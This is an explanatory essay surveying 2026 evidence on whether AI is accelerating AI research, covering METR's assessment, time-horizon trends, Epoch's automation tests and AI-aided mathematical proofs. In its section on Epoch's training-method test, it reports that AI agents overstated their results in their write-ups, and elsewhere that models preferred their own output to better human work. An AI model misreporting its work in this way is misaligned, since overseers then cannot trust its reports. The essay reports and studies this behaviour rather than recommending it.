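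METR agrees that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. The disagreement is about why progress stayed fast in 2026, and Anthropic has redacted METR's reasons for attributing this mainly to AI. Benchmark scores alone can't settle the question. Another rise in pace at Anthropic, or a second one at OpenAI, would be harder to explain as the late arrival of an old technique.

### Much faster researchers, somewhat faster progress

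If AI did double the pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates by how much. (Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment.) The calculation goes like this:

1. Models improve through more training compute and through better software. If each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, doubling the total from two units to four without faster growth in compute requires three units from software.
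2. Cotra allows for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it, and assumes that software is improving two to three times as fast as before.
3. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and computing power matter equally, research output rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase by a factor of four to nine.
4. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, the necessary increase may be about tenfold.

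This is close to the roughly twelvefold increase that Anthropic staff have informally reported. But Cotra's calculation assumes that AI caused most of the acceleration, so the match isn't independent evidence that it did. People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In an early 2025 experiment, METR found that experienced software developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, although they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

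METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, but many developers didn't want to take part if they might have to work without AI. Those who did take part therefore probably gained less from AI than those who declined. METR thinks developers were probably getting more done with AI by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more (METR, 2026).

Code output is easier to measure, but it is a poor guide to discovery. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's developers produced about eight times as much code as they did before coding agents. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March, the company surveyed 130 employees, whose median estimate was that its Mythos Preview model increased their output fourfold. Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower.

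If half of a 100-hour research project is coding and AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the project still takes 50 hours of reading, thinking and checking plus about six hours of coding, so it goes only 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, nevertheless calculates from several standard economic models that coding agents alone have more than doubled an Anthropic researcher's output. Researchers can gain more than the example suggests if they write extra code to replace some of their other work. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

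OpenAI likewise doesn't expect overall progress to keep up with its growing output of code and experiments. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it says that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Its AI agents are also much better at some parts of research than others. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs finished models.

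The acceleration at Anthropic counts against the most pessimistic view of the chip shortage, that extra research labour is useless without extra computing power. Davidson (2026) makes this point in *Updates from METR report* but thinks chips could still become the limit later. Davidson sees METR's result as strong evidence that AI will soon be able to do all AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

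### Longer tasks, with less reliability

METR also measures the length of tasks AI can handle. It has skilled people complete a large set of mostly software tasks and records how long each one takes. A model's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. The longest was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

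A 27-hour horizon means that a model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, not that it works for that long. A tenfold increase in the horizon is also harder to achieve at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

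The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, so an estimated horizon of 27 hours might be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

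Data from real research give much shorter task lengths than benchmarks do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) takes the task length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time and compares benchmark estimates of it with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's central estimate works out at about 12 minutes.

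This conflicts with METR's result less than it seems to, because 80% success is a much stricter standard than 50%. OpenAI's agents fail one in five research tasks that take people 12 minutes, but Udinmwen reports that they complete 46% of those that take two to four hours. Real work also comes with vague instructions, and some of the tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Even so, Naam's comparison is a good reason not to assume that a model with a 27-hour horizon could replace a researcher for several days. Long projects have many steps, and small failure rates add up unless someone catches the errors.

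Time horizons mainly indicate how much an individual AI system can do before a person has to step in, not how good its ideas are. Kinniment and colleagues therefore added tasks that require more judgement. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

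### Can AI find a better way to train AI?

AI models can write a lot of useful code by applying methods they learned from people. Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a method themselves. It chose a recently published training technique that the models had never seen, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch then asked AI agents to find a new method that would produce the same improvement.

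Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 only 2%. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, call the results underwhelming. The agents also overstated their results in their write-ups.

Epoch also tried two newer models that already knew about the technique. They did better, though they still didn't fully solve the task. This fits the idea that current models are better at using inherited knowledge than at adding to it, but the newer models were also more capable in general, so prior knowledge may not explain the whole improvement.

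The test sets a high standard because Epoch chose a human idea that had worked. Most human researchers looking for an equally good method would probably fail too, and few would publish their failures. A fairer comparison would give many people and many agents the same problem and computing budget. Testing a single technique also can't establish how often AI would succeed across the field.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents more freedom. The agents worked on two research questions that people had already studied but whose results were not yet published, so the agents couldn't have read the answers. They did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show how engineering can stop being the bottleneck before research judgement does.

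Epoch found similar weaknesses when it gave models its own work to do. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an October test with 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% when graded against the standard Epoch expects of its staff.

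In November Epoch published results for newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models compared fully met Epoch's standard on any task, although two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

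Human technology grew largely because people modified and combined what they had inherited, so reusing ideas isn't a weakness in itself. Cumulative progress suffers more when agents settle for their first attempt, which produces little variety, or can't recognise better work, which makes it hard for them to select what to keep. Running more copies wouldn't overcome either weakness unless something outside the agents, such as a reliable test, did the selecting.

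These results don't show what later models will be able to do. The best average on Epoch's tasks rose by 17 points between its October and November reports. Better training may also reduce specific bad habits quickly, since it is easy to instruct a model to make several attempts and compare them. Judgement about which research question matters is harder to train, because the answer may take months to become clear and experts may still disagree about it then.

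### Where AI has gone beyond what people knew

In mathematics, AI has clearly made original discoveries. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. By July, the Fable model had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when equations built from polynomials can be reversed. In November, mathematicians using AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

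The models can't have produced these results by simply repeating the written record, because the answers weren't in it. They also didn't find them by exhaustive search. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao writes that brute force would have been very unlikely to find the counterexample, although anyone can verify it extremely quickly. The models' knowledge of many branches of mathematics may have helped.

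The ease of checking matters at least as much. A mathematician or a model can quickly discard thousands of failed attempts if the one that works is easy to recognise. Proofs take longer to check than counterexamples, but computers can do much of the checking. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI both released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem concerning what kinds of calculation are inherently hard. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes that both came with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step.

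Results in AI research can rarely be checked this quickly or conclusively. Researchers usually have to train a model with a new method to learn whether it works. The result may depend on chance, and a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. A mathematical proof can be checked without such a trial, and a correct proof stays correct. Unreliability that would ruin a long engineering project may also be harmless in mathematics, because only one attempt has to be right.

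The mathematical results are strong evidence against the view that AI can only rearrange what people have already discovered. They are weaker evidence that AI could improve itself just as quickly, because they leave out the slow experiments involved in AI research. They do suggest that self-improvement might go fastest where changes can be tested quickly. For example, if a change is meant to make a program run faster without altering its answers, an agent can test it in seconds and keep it only if it works.

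### More hypotheses than scientists can test

In sciences outside mathematics, AI has made it easier to produce ideas but not to test them. *AI in Science* (2026), by Codreanu and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. They reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and almost half said they used it every day. Saving seven hours in a 40-hour week would let scientists do about 21% more work if they spent all of that time on research.

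The scientists' backlogs may be more informative than the hours saved. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. If a laboratory can run ten experiments a month, and AI helps its scientists think of 15 worthwhile ones instead of ten, the backlog grows by five a month but the number of results stays the same. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking.

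People find it hard to judge how many hours AI saves them, as METR's experiment with developers showed, and a longer list of hypotheses is useful only if the added ones are good. The survey also covers science in general, whereas AI researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow or for a telescope to become free. An agent can start many of their experiments itself, though the researchers do have to wait for chips.

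A larger backlog of untested ideas is mainly evidence about the slow trial and error that also held back human technology. We can't infer from it how long the delay will last, because later models may be better at predicting which experiments will fail. If they only get better at producing plausible ideas, the backlog will keep growing.
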